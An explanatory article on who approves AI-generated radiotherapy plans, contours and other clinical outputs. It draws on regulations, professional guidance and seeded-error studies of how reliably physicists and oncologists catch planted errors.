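# Who Signs for AI-Generated Treatment Plans, Drug Candidates and Image Readings: Human Sign-off and Whether It Catches Errors

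## What a sign-off is and what it needs in order to work

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named, authorised person that allows something to move to its next step. In medicine, people increasingly sign off on the output of AI systems, such as tumour outlines, radiation plans, proposed drugs, scan readings and treatment advice. Law and professional rules require a person to approve most of these before they reach a patient, and the usual hope is that this person will catch mistakes. To test whether reviewers do, researchers have given them outputs containing errors that the researchers already knew about.

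Radiotherapy for prostate cancer shows how sign-off works. The aim is to give the prostate a high dose of radiation while sparing the bladder and rectum beside it, so somebody first has to draw outlines of these organs, called contours, on a scan. According to *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection*, a review of the field, doctors and planning staff traditionally drew contours by hand, which took hours and gave results that varied from person to person. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes prototype software called the Radiation Planning Assistant. A member of staff fills in a form with the dose, the areas to treat and the safety margins, and a radiation oncologist (the doctor in charge of the treatment) approves it. The software then draws the contours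 and works out how the machine should aim its beams. Treatment starts only after the finished plan has been reviewed and approved by both an oncologist and a medical physicist, the certified professional who checks that a plan is technically sound and matches the prescription.

Any output that waits for a person to accept, change or reject it is a candidate. Besides contours and plans there are three other common kinds:

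- A molecule: a chemical structure that a model proposes as a possible drug. Chemists decide whether to make it and, much later, a company decides whether to test it in people.
- An image reading: for example, software that marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and gives a probability, which a radiologist then confirms or overrules.
- Advice: a suggested diagnosis or treatment, such as a junior doctor in a busy emergency department might get for a patient with chest pain.

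### The three jobs of a signature

A signature on a candidate authorises the next step, records that somebody made a check, and names the person who will answer for the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records distinguish between these functions. *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The rule does not govern radiotherapy plans in general, but the same distinction applies to them.

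A signature authorises the work and names the person to ask about it, whether or not that person checked it. It also records a check, and that record is true only if the person made one. Court and colleagues gave five physicists 20 automatically made prostate plans, four of which had the wrong safety margin. Planners start from the clinical target volume (CTV), the tissue to be treated, and add a few millimetres for movement and set-up error to get the planning target volume (PTV). For the prostate, the written instructions asked for 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. The four faulty plans had 3 mm all round, because the researchers had deliberately entered the wrong number on the form. Two of the five physicists did not comment on the margins of any plan and missed all four errors. In real clinical work, their signatures would have released the plans for treatment and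 shown whom to ask about them, but would have been worthless as evidence that anybody had looked at the margins.

Naming a person makes them accountable, which means they must explain the decision and bear its professional or legal consequences. Liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm, may fall on the clinician, the employer or the manufacturer.

### What a check needs

The check works only if the reviewer has the authority to reject the candidate, the information that would reveal the error, the skill to see it, and enough time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) give fuller versions of these requirements for anyone who oversees an AI system.

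The person signing off must have real authority. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. A physicist who can formally reject a treatment plan does not have authority in this sense if the clinic uses the plan to treat the patient anyway.

In the prostate case, the physicists lacked information they needed. They had the written instructions with the correct margins, but not the request form with the wrong ones. The plans also looked fine because the software had aimed the dose at the target it had drawn, which was too small. The instructions required 98% of the prostate target to receive at least 57 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The median figure was 59.0 gray for the target used in planning, but only 56.2 gray for the target with the correct margin, which fails the requirement. A reviewer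 who checked only whether the plan met its dose goals would have missed the error.

Skill matters too, though more experience does not always help. The physicists who did check margins said they were difficult to measure by hand, because a margin is three-dimensional and some of the structures are small. Their experience ranged from three months to ten years, with no visible effect on who caught the errors. Experience did seem to matter in an earlier experiment, reported in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022). Without a checklist, half of the experienced physicists and none of the trainees found a planted error in which the dose did not cover the target as intended. The trainees also reported spending less time on each plan, so skill may not be the whole explanation.

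Time pressure makes even a skilled reviewer less effective. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift and using a system that has usually been right. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

A reviewer can have all four and still not use them. Sterz and colleagues therefore also require the right intentions and self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. They point out that accountability may make reviewers more careful but can also discourage them from overriding the output. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override and is unsure how to justify one may find it easier to leave the output alone.

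Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could affect it, knew enough about the situation, and were in control of their own actions. On this view, a physicist who signs but could not have found the error is formally accountable without being morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Overseers seem to notice this. In an experiment on a drone crash, *Don't blame me (2026)* found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings describe how people feel, and a court or professional regulator might well judge responsibility differently.

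### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when the software marks a harmless spot as cancer and the radiologist agrees. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software didn't flag it.

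*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how software alerts affected prescribing errors. Correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than with no software. I think this last result is the most worrying for sign-off, because a missing alert leaves nothing on the screen to disagree with.

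Anchoring is a different problem, in which the reviewer checks the draft but stays too close to it. Suppose software draws a contour 5 mm too wide, and an oncologist who would have drawn it correctly on a blank scan trims it by only 2 mm. The oncologist noticed the error, but the contour is still 3 mm too wide.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of correct cases that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Either can mislead on its own. A reviewer who flagged every plan without opening it, for example, would have a detection rate of 100%. In the prostate study, three of the five physicists caught every wrong margin, but their specificities were 13%, 31% and 63%. The one with the lowest specificity flagged 18 of the 20 plans, including 14 of the 16 with correct margins.

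### Counting errors by planting them

In ordinary practice nobody knows the detection rate, because the errors that everyone misses go uncounted. Researchers can measure it with a seeded-error study, in which they place known errors among the cases under review and count how many the reviewers find. Nealon and colleagues gave eight physicists ten automatically generated plans each, five of which contained a deliberate error, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. Working in their usual way, the physicists caught the error in 27 of the 40 reviews of flawed plans, or 68%.

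These studies are limited by their small size. With five reviewers, one person's habits can move the result by 20 percentage points. All five physicists in the prostate study also came from one institution.

A bigger issue is that errors are far too common in these studies. Half of the plans in the checklist study were faulty, and in a well-known experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays), the supposed AI gave a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, argues that the mammogram figures cannot carry over directly to practice, partly for this reason and partly because the readings had no clinical consequences. The error rate matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets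 when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Reviewers in these studies also know that they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this by adding 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, where half the cases had cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study. They missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The settings differed in other ways too, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole gap, but the laboratory results suggest that it explains a good part.

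Seeded-error studies may not always make reviewers look better than they are, because real stakes can also make people more cautious about a machine. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes a study in which a clinician who did not know which plans came from software judged 89% of the software's plans acceptable. The treating physicians' choice of the software's plans fell by 21% once real patients were involved, even though reviewers had rated those plans as better.

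### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach patients depends on the software and the reviewer together:

errors reaching patients = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 plans. The numbers are illustrative except for the 67%, which is the share of 113 errors that physicists' checks caught in a study by Gopan and colleagues, cited by Nealon and colleagues.

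| Situation | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, careful review | 2% | 67% | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Better software, weaker review | 1% | 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Better software, equally careful review | 1% | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Original software, very weak review | 2% | 20% | 4.0 | 16.0 |

Better software can reduce harm even when human review gets worse. In the second row, the reviewer misses most of the errors, but patients are still slightly safer than before. The weaker review cancels most of the benefit of the better software. If the detection rate fell below 34%, patients would be worse off than with the original software.

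Better software may weaken the check, because errors become rarer, rare errors are harder to find, and people relax. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some with help from AI of varying quality. According to a summary published by the Innovation Growth Lab, which lists trials of this kind, recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. A study of recruiters can't show whether the same happens to physicists or radiologists, or by how much.

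For simplicity, the formula treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to find, and it ignores the harm reviewers do when they "correct" a plan that was right. It also covers only one reviewer. A second reviewer reduces the number further, but by less if both look at the same screen and miss the same things. An oncologist and a physicist might easily do so when a plan meets every dose goal for the wrong target.

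The second and fourth rows also show why a hospital can't judge its reviewers by how many errors they catch. Reviewers catch four errors per 1,000 plans in both rows, but six errors reach patients in one and sixteen in the other. The hospital's records of corrected plans would look the same in either case.

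## Who approves a radiotherapy plan

At least four people normally handle a radiotherapy plan before the first treatment, and each is responsible for a different part of it. In the United States, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), the professional body for medical physicists, has set out who should do what. Xia, Sintay and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a*, describe the minimum the association considers prudent in any clinic, however small. They wrote with human planners in mind, so their guideline is a good baseline for seeing what AI changes.

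### From prescription to first treatment

When a man is to have radiotherapy for prostate cancer, his radiation oncologist writes a prescription that gives the part of the body, the type of beam, the total dose and the number of sessions (called fractions) it will be spread over. Radiation therapists, who run the scanner and the treatment machine, then check his identity, his signed consent and the site to be treated before they take a planning scan.

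The oncologist then draws the contours of the tumour and the CTV. A planner, usually a physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in working out doses), may add the margin for the PTV and outline the bladder and rectum, provided the oncologist has given clear written instructions. If an organ is hard to make out on the scan, the oncologist should draw it. The oncologist has to review and approve all the contours before approving the plan.

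The planner then arranges the beams, calculates the dose and does a self-check. The example list from Xia and colleagues includes whether the patient and scan are correct, whether the organ outlines look reasonable, whether the PTV has stray fragments, and whether anyone has dealt with the software's warnings. If the goals conflict, for instance when the beams can't spare the rectum without underdosing the prostate, the planner consults the oncologist and they record the compromise. The planner has just built the plan and knows it better than anyone who sees it later, but the self-check doesn't release it for treatment.

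The oncologist and the medical physicist both approve the finished plan. The oncologist is "ultimately responsible for the quality of an accepted treatment plan", which includes the contours, the dose to each organ and the coverage of the tumour. The physicist reviews what Xia and colleagues call the plan's integrity, which means that its parts agree with each other and the machine can deliver it as written. The physicist compares the dose in the plan with the prescribed dose, and checks that a second, separate dose calculation comes within 5% of the first and that the isocentre, the point around which the machine turns, matches the marks on the patient's skin. In a US incident-reporting system, 15% of reported events involved a wrong isocentre. Both reviews should take place before the first treatment session. They should be done in the planning software because a printed report can leave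 things out.

Quality and integrity overlap in practice. The physicist's list includes checking whether plan quality and dose figures are "reasonable". Xia and colleagues say that judging a prescription's accuracy is beyond a physicist's training and responsibility, but they expect physicists to know the common treatments well enough to notice an obvious mistake. The safety margin doesn't fit clearly into either category. The oncologist specifies it, the planner draws it and the oncologist approves the result, but the example list for physicists doesn't include measuring it. That might partly explain why some physicists in the prostate experiment by Court and colleagues overlooked the margins.

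A radiation therapist makes the last check before treatment. It covers the patient's photograph, the consent form, the signed prescription, the side of the body, the number of fractions, and whether the machine could collide with the patient or the couch. Some items deliberately repeat the physicist's check. For much of the list, though, the therapist checks whether two records agree or whether someone else has approved something. A plan with the same error in every record, such as a neat but misplaced contour, would pass.

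After treatment starts, a physicist or a colleague working under one reviews the chart at least once every five fractions, and the first of these reviews should recheck the plan for gross errors. If someone withdraws an approval, treatment has to stop. Xia and colleagues also allow for clinics that don't have the staff for every review. For example, if no physicist is on call during a night emergency, an oncologist may do the initial review alone, and a physicist then reviews the plan on the next business day.

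The AAPM's TG-275 is a fuller report on the same subject. Its working group surveyed the association's members, then listed the ways each step can go wrong and ranked them by risk (a failure mode and effects analysis). TG-275 gives the physicist more to check than the minimum standard does, and it also reviews the research on automated checking. Xia and colleagues say they moved some of those items from the physicist to planners and therapists, partly with poorly resourced clinics in mind, so the minimum standard relies more on the planner.

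### What the law requires

These are professional standards. The law asks for less in some places and covers different ground in others.

Two US federal rules come closest to requiring a sign-off. The first, eCFR's *§ 35.40 Written directives*, requires an "authorized user", here a radiation oncologist authorised to use the material, to sign and date a written directive before treatment. For treatment from an external radioactive source, the directive must give the total dose, the dose per fraction, the number of fractions and the treatment site. In an emergency, the order can be oral, but a written directive must follow within 48 hours. If the oncologist changes the directive partway through a course, they must sign the change before the next fraction.

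The companion rule, eCFR's *§ 35.41 Procedures for administrations requiring a written directive* (2002), requires the clinic to have written procedures that give "high confidence" that the right patient receives what the directive orders. Those procedures must include checking dose calculations, whether made by a person or a computer, and checking that computer-generated figures were transferred correctly to the treatment machine. The rule does not reserve these checks for a physicist or require a signature on them. Neither rule requires anyone to sign the contours, so a plan could satisfy both and still deliver the right dose to a badly drawn target.

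Both rules apply only to byproduct material, a legal category of radioactive material that includes the sources used in brachytherapy (radiotherapy from inside the body). Most external-beam treatment now uses a linear accelerator, which makes its beam electrically and contains no such source. States regulate accelerators, and their rules differ. The legal duty to sign the plan for the man with prostate cancer therefore depends on which state his clinic is in, though the AAPM's standard is the same nationwide.

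UK law covers both accelerators and radioactive sources, and it assigns duties to people. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, names four duty holders in *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*: the employer, the referrer, the practitioner and the operator. In the prostate case, the employer is the hospital trust, which writes the procedures the others must follow. The referrer is the doctor who sends the patient for treatment. The practitioner, normally the oncologist, justifies the exposure by deciding that its benefit outweighs its harm. An operator is anyone who carries out a practical part of the work, such as scanning, contouring, calculating the dose or running the machine, so a single plan can have many operators.

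The *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, as originally worded, make operators responsible for each practical aspect of an exposure that they carry out. The government updated the regulations in 2024, according to its *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*.

The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), a UK professional body, reads these regulations as "a legal requirement for individual accountability". In the institute's March 2024 advice note, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, Langmack and Lane raise this requirement because staff often can't see how an AI system got from its input to its output. They don't spell out the legal argument, but the wording of the regulations supports them. An employer may allocate practical tasks to "individuals entitled to act", who need adequate training or supervision. Software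 can't be entitled in this way, so if it outlines the bladder, a person still has to take responsibility for the outline. Langmack and Lane conclude that AI should support operators and not replace them for the foreseeable future, and they ask regulators, manufacturers and professional bodies to define who is responsible for what.

### Which steps disappear when software does the planning

Contouring software is already routine in many places. According to the American Society for Radiation Oncology, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 70 AI devices directly relevant to the specialty. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine contouring products in September 2023, on condition that a health professional reviews the contours before use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) adds that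 commercial products did not yet outline the visible tumour, so the oncologist still had to do it.

*الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق*, an Arabic news report in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a September 2026 study in which an automated system planned lung treatments for 33 patients in about eight minutes each, compared with two to three hours for specialists. Three doctors who didn't know where each plan came from judged 87.9% of the automated plans acceptable without changes.

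A larger study, ARCHERY, tested software that does both jobs in more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. The Greek outlet Insider.gr reports in *Η χρήση ΑΙ στην ακτινοθεραπεία φέρνει πιο κοντά την εξάλειψη του καρκίνου* that the software planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancers and 85% of prostate cancers. Those are good results, but somebody would still need to notice the roughly one in seven prostate plans that fell short of that standard.

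The table shows what happens to each step when software draws the contours and makes the plan. The last column follows the AAPM's division of duties.

| Step | Done by hand | Done with software | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Oncologist | Oncologist | Oncologist |
| Tumour and CTV | Oncologist | Software for some sites, otherwise the oncologist | Oncologist |
| PTV margin | Planner, from written instructions | Software, from a number on a request form | Oncologist |
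| Organ contours | Planner or oncologist | Software | Oncologist |
| Beams and dose | Planner | Software | Oncologist and physicist |
| Self-check of the plan | Planner | Nobody, unless the clinic reassigns it | No formal approval |
| Plan and chart review | Physicist | Physicist | Physicist |
| Pre-treatment check | Therapist | Therapist | Therapist |

Automated planning keeps all the formal approvals but removes the planner's work and the self-check that came with it. A planner who spends two hours arranging beams around a bladder has plenty of chances to notice that the bladder looks odd. The oncologist and the physicist now first see the plan when it is finished, and no one is clearly responsible for the checks that Xia and colleagues moved from the physicist to the planner. A clinic could give them back to the physicist or automate some of them. Xia and colleagues consider programs good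 at comparing numbers and finding missing approvals, but not yet a substitute for a careful look at the dose in three dimensions.

Automation also adds a step in which the oncologist approves the request form. The wrong margins entered the plans at this step in the prostate experiment. The oncologist who signs this short form decides much of what the planner used to work out, so whoever reviews the plan later needs to see the form too.

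Dividing these duties seems hard in practice. Asharq Al-Awsat also describes a national survey of Italian radiotherapy departments, published in August 2026. Departments often had the equipment they needed, but had trouble fitting the tools into daily work, controlling quality and organising responsibilities within the team.

The next generation of tools may change what the approver has to decide. Carlos Cardenas and Mark Waddle, who chair ASTRO's task force on AI, write in *AIGRT* (ASTROnews, spring 2026) that they expect software to adjust its own settings within fixed limits, run several rounds of planning and give people a shortlist to choose from. Picking the best plan from a shortlist is easier than deciding whether any of them is safe, and a reviewer could do the first while believing they had done the second. If all the plans share a wrong contour, comparing them won't reveal it.

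### What professional bodies ask of reviewers

The Royal College of Radiologists, whose members include the UK's clinical oncologists, gives the most detailed advice. Its main principle is that whoever approves an AI-drawn contour is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. The College considers the roles under the UK radiation regulations unchanged. The approver is usually an oncologist, but local procedures can allow a therapeutic radiographer (the UK term for a radiation therapist) or a dosimetrist to approve contours. The AAPM's minimum is stricter and requires the oncologist to approve every contour.

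The guidance also leaves some doubt about who has final responsibility. Elsewhere it says the clinical oncologist takes "ultimate responsibility" for reviewed contours. If a dosimetrist approves the contour of a rectum and an oncologist then approves the plan built on it, both could be ultimately responsible for the contour, or each could assume that the other is. The college says departments should make clear who has overall responsibility for checking and editing.

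*Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and 14 co-authors, 2026) sets out consensus recommendations that keep overall responsibility with the approver and describe the people who use the software as operators of a medical device. On that view, the approver needs to know how the device tends to fail as well as the relevant anatomy.

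Contouring software tends to make unfamiliar errors, and some are hard to see because its contours have smooth edges and plausible shapes. It may leave out the bowel wall next to a pocket of gas, end the spinal cord contour too early or skip a slice of the scan. Metal hips and unusual anatomy, such as a horseshoe kidney, can also cause errors. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore treats reviewing contours as a separate skill from drawing them, with its own training. It also suggests that reviewers contour some cases by hand so that they don't lose the ability.

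In the review it describes, the clinician checks each structure in turn, on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the target and the organs closest to it. The clinician should concentrate on areas where the dose falls steeply over a few millimetres, because errors matter most there. An edit is worth making only if it would affect the treatment plan.

A department might show that a review took place by using checklists, renaming contours once someone has checked them, or measuring how far the approved contour differs from the software's draft. The last measure is ambiguous, because if the two are repeatedly identical, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking the drafts.

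The college calls protected time for this review "essential", wants it written into job plans and asks for more of it where the software is known to be weak. It doesn't say how many minutes a case needs, so clinicians could disagree about how much to allow with managers, who may have bought the software to save time. Suppose contouring a case by hand takes an hour and checking the software's contours takes 20 minutes. If the department books another patient into the 40 minutes saved, the first difficult case will reduce the time left to check the next one.

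Ireland's National Cancer Control Programme (NCCP) is more optimistic, estimating in its *Position Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiation Oncology* (2024) that AI saves more than 50–70% of contouring time, depending on the part of the body. It describes manual contouring as rapidly becoming obsolete. The NCCP requires human oversight of every AI tool and leaves ultimate responsibility with "clinical teams". A team is harder to hold to account than a named approver, and the NCCP lists unclear responsibility for final decisions among the main challenges. It asks for staff training, local testing and gradual introduction of the tools. It also asks for dedicated time for a national working group, but not for the clinicians who review contours.

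Langmack and Lane agree with the college. They warn hospitals not to expect dramatic short-term savings from AI and advise against using it to cut staff. Hospitals are under pressure to do so. The *ROECSG report*, a survey of AI use in radiation oncology, cites 2023 figures in which 93% of US practitioners reported staff shortages and 53% acknowledged treatment delays.

ASTRO's advice so far is more general. In ASTROnews, Cardenas and Waddle treat AI output as the start of human review and keep clinical teams responsible for decisions. They think safety depends more on how a clinic designs its workflow than on the model. The workflow determines where the tool may act, what it may change, what it must record and what a person must explicitly approve. They also point out that many practices are small and can't test every product themselves, so vendors need to be clearer about training data,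 limitations and updates. These principles are sensible, but too broad for a physicist to turn into a checklist for reviewing plans. The task force has promised a more detailed white paper, which ASTRO does not appear to have published as of early October 2026.

### Approving a new plan while the patient waits

The reviewers described so far have hours or days to check a plan. Online adaptive radiotherapy removes most of that time. Over several weeks of treatment, a tumour can shrink and the organs around it can move. Clinics have traditionally allowed for this with wider margins, which expose more healthy tissue to radiation. In the adaptive method, staff scan the patient at the start of a session, and software updates the contours and recalculates the dose. Staff then correct and approve the new plan and treat the patient, who stays on the couch throughout.

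Xia and colleagues don't discuss this method, but they treat any change that affects the dose as a new plan, which needs a new initial review. Taken literally, that rule would require 20 rounds of approval instead of one for a course of 20 fractions with a new plan each day. A computer can repeat the dose calculation quickly, but clinics often also check complex plans before the first treatment by firing the beam at a measuring device, which they can't do with a patient on the couch. The new plan also gradually goes out of date during a slow, careful review, because the bladder keeps filling.

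The Royal College of Radiologists wants online planning to meet the same standards as the original plan. It also accepts that time will be short, and calls for an efficient process and properly trained staff. These demands conflict, because a team in a hurry will not check every structure on every slice. The best a reviewer can do is probably to check the target and the structures nearest to it first. The software also needs training on images from the treatment machine, because a model trained on planning scans may not work well on them.

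Daily imaging allows clinics to use smaller margins, and the college warns that they can then no longer rely on large margins to absorb contouring errors. A 3 mm error that a wide margin would have covered could leave part of the tumour underdosed.

It is also unclear who should sign every day. Under the AAPM's rules, an oncologist would approve the contours at each session, while under UK procedures a trained radiographer could do it. There is a precedent in high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which a machine briefly moves a radioactive source into the body, and some clinics already make and review a new plan for each treatment. US regulators require an authorised physician to be at the console during treatment, and Xia and colleagues want that physician and the physicist present to approve the record of the procedure. To copy this arrangement, a clinic with an adaptive accelerator would need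 both people on hand for every patient, every day.

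## What plan review catches

Physicists missed errors in treatment plans long before software could make a plan on its own. How often they catch errors in plans made by people is the baseline for judging how well they review automated ones.

### Plans made by people

The earliest figures come from near misses, errors that staff noticed before any patient was harmed. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review for Detecting Errors* (2015), a conference abstract from the University of Washington, examined 315 potentially serious near misses from one institution's reporting system. Physicists could have caught 73 of these errors at their pre-treatment review, but caught only 31 (42%). Gopan, Zeng and colleagues later published a fuller count of 522 near misses over three years in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (2016).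 Of the 125 detectable errors that went through the physicists' review, they caught 47 (38%).

Near-miss reports could overstate or understate how often reviewers catch errors. They leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the real detection rate may be lower. But a physicist who spots a mistake and gets it fixed in five minutes may not file a report, and counting those catches would raise the rate.

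Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) measured detection directly in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* by planting errors in mock charts. They took the 17 errors that scored highest for frequency and severity in incident reports and spread them over six charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would at work, and at least six of them saw each chart. Of 113 chances to catch an error, the physicists caught 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). The interval may be a little too narrow because the same eight people reviewed the same 17 errors.

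Detection varied greatly with the type of error. Physicists noticed 92% of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose. They noticed a wrong isocentre in 93% of reviews when it showed in the simulated X-ray images that staff use to position the patient, but in only 38% when the mistake was in the planning system. Nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, but the interval for that result, 0% to 39%, implies only six reviews, so it's weak evidence that physicists never see this error.

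Oncologists also check each other's plans, often at a weekly meeting called chart rounds. For *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped 20 plans with simulated errors into these meetings. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

*Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020) reports, however, that more and more of the senior doctors learned about the secret study while it was running. The detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four. The earlier figure is probably closer to the rate when nobody expects a test, although most of the planted errors were in palliative cases, which doctors may review less strictly. The meetings were also rushed, with an average of 75 seconds spent on each case. The group caught 75% of the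 errors in the first half hour but only 25% in the last.

More recent figures from routine work suggest that errors still get past physicists. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, ran a checking program on 159 plans that physicists had already approved and found at least one error in 37.1% of them. In a separate batch of 463 plans that physicists had not yet seen, the program found at least one error in 48.6%. Most of the errors in the unreviewed plans were minor. The most common error in both batches was a mismatch between the imaging the doctor had prescribed and the imaging staff had scheduled.

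Semeniuk and Wroe found that physicists were good at catching many severe errors, such as a wrong dose or treatment site, but errors in contours and in the instructions for shifting the patient into position still got through. Errors in items the oncologist is responsible for, including contours and prescriptions, appeared in 14.9% of plans before the physicists' review and 16.9% after it. These figures come from two different sets of plans, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, but they are no evidence that the review removed many errors of this type. The program could also miss errors. For example, it could find a gap in a contour, but a person still had to judge whether the contour was in the right place.

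### Automated plans, with and without a checklist

The main seeded-error studies of fully automated plans come from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which is developing the Radiation Planning Assistant. In the checklist study by Nealon and colleagues, the eight physicists, working unaided, caught 27 of 40 errors (68%), almost the same as the 67% detection rate for the mock charts. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, since the two studies used different errors and different physicists.

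After a two-week break, the same physicists reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 errors, or 88%. The checklist probably accounts for some of the improvement, but they might have improved without it, because they had already reviewed ten such plans and knew how the software laid out its reports. If half of the physicists had used the checklist in the first round, the researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

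A second experiment avoided this problem by having each participant do only one round. Nealon and colleagues randomly assigned trainee physicists, known as residents, to work with or without a shorter checklist of 18 items. Those without the checklist caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and those with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). Practice can't explain this gap, but chance might (p = 0.08). All the residents who dropped out were in the checklist group, so the six in that group who finished may have been more diligent than average.

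The counts for the residents are more reliable than the published averages. Nealon and colleagues report that residents without the list caught an average of 2.9 errors each, but 21 errors among eight residents averages 2.6. A t-test using 2.6 reproduces their p-value of 0.08, while using 2.9 gives about 0.2, so the 2.9 is probably a mistake.

Some errors were again much harder to catch than others. Physicists caught only 25% of errors in normalisation, the step that scales the whole dose up or down, without the checklist and 75% with it. No resident working without the shorter list noticed that the dose didn't cover a target as intended, and only 17% of those using it did. Nealon and colleagues suspect the residents were too inexperienced to spot this error, because targets based on groups of lymph nodes are hard to judge by eye.

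### Checks before the plan exists

People also approve what goes into a plan made with the Radiation Planning Assistant. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors at three of these approval steps. They told participants that the purpose was to test how easy the software was to use, and didn't mention possible errors. The table gives the results as counts.

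| Step | Reviewers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Request form, original layout | 4 oncology residents | 6 of 8 |
| Request form, new layout | 5 other oncology residents | 10 of 10 |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | 13 of 15 |
| Contours, before the restart | 1 physicist | 1 of 2 |
| Contours, after the restart | 3 physicists | 0 of 3 |

In the request form step, the residents checked the software's form against the patient's prescription. All four caught a wrong dose, but two missed an error in the lymph nodes to be treated. They said the nodes were easy to overlook in a dense list, so the researchers separated them by side of the body. The five new residents then caught both errors. This result is encouraging, but the test was small, with five people reviewing two errors each.

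Four of the five therapists caught all three errors in the CT scans. The fifth pointed out all three aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway. This therapist's recorded score was one catch out of three. In a clinic, the approvals would have let the faulty scans through even though the therapist had noticed the errors.

The contour test went worst. The researchers had deleted ten slices from one target and cut away one side of another. The first physicist caught one of the two errors, but the researchers then stopped because a software bug made the system wrongly report that nobody had edited the contours. They fixed the bug and started again with five plans instead of ten. They also dropped the target with the missing side, because of feedback that physicists would leave a target's accuracy to the doctor. All three remaining physicists overlooked the missing slices, the only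 contour error left in the test.

The physicists gave several reasons. They had to upload a file and match each organ's name before they could look at the contours, so the step felt like a chore needed to get the plan moving. They had to read a long PDF instead of using their normal planning software. Some felt uncomfortable questioning a doctor's judgement on contours, which weren't part of their own job. Nealon and colleagues concluded that they couldn't rely on this step to catch contour errors and that oncologists would have to check the contours thoroughly before approving the plan.

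Three physicists and one error are too few to estimate a detection rate. The physicists' reasons are more useful, because they would apply in any clinic that asks people to approve something they don't consider their responsibility.

### Two wrong numbers on the request form

The prostate experiment by Court and colleagues tested what happens when an error on the request form reaches the finished plan. Besides the four plans with wrong margins, it included plans with a wrong prescription, and one had both errors. The five physicists worked in their normal planning software and were told to assume that a doctor had already reviewed each plan. Half of the 20 scans came from a collection of patients with unusual anatomy, which gave the reviewers other things to find. They commented on contours, unmet dose limits and a metal hip, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

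A wrong prescription was fairly easy to spot. The form listed 66 gray to the prostate and the written instructions called for 60, so a physicist only had to compare two numbers. Nobody flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

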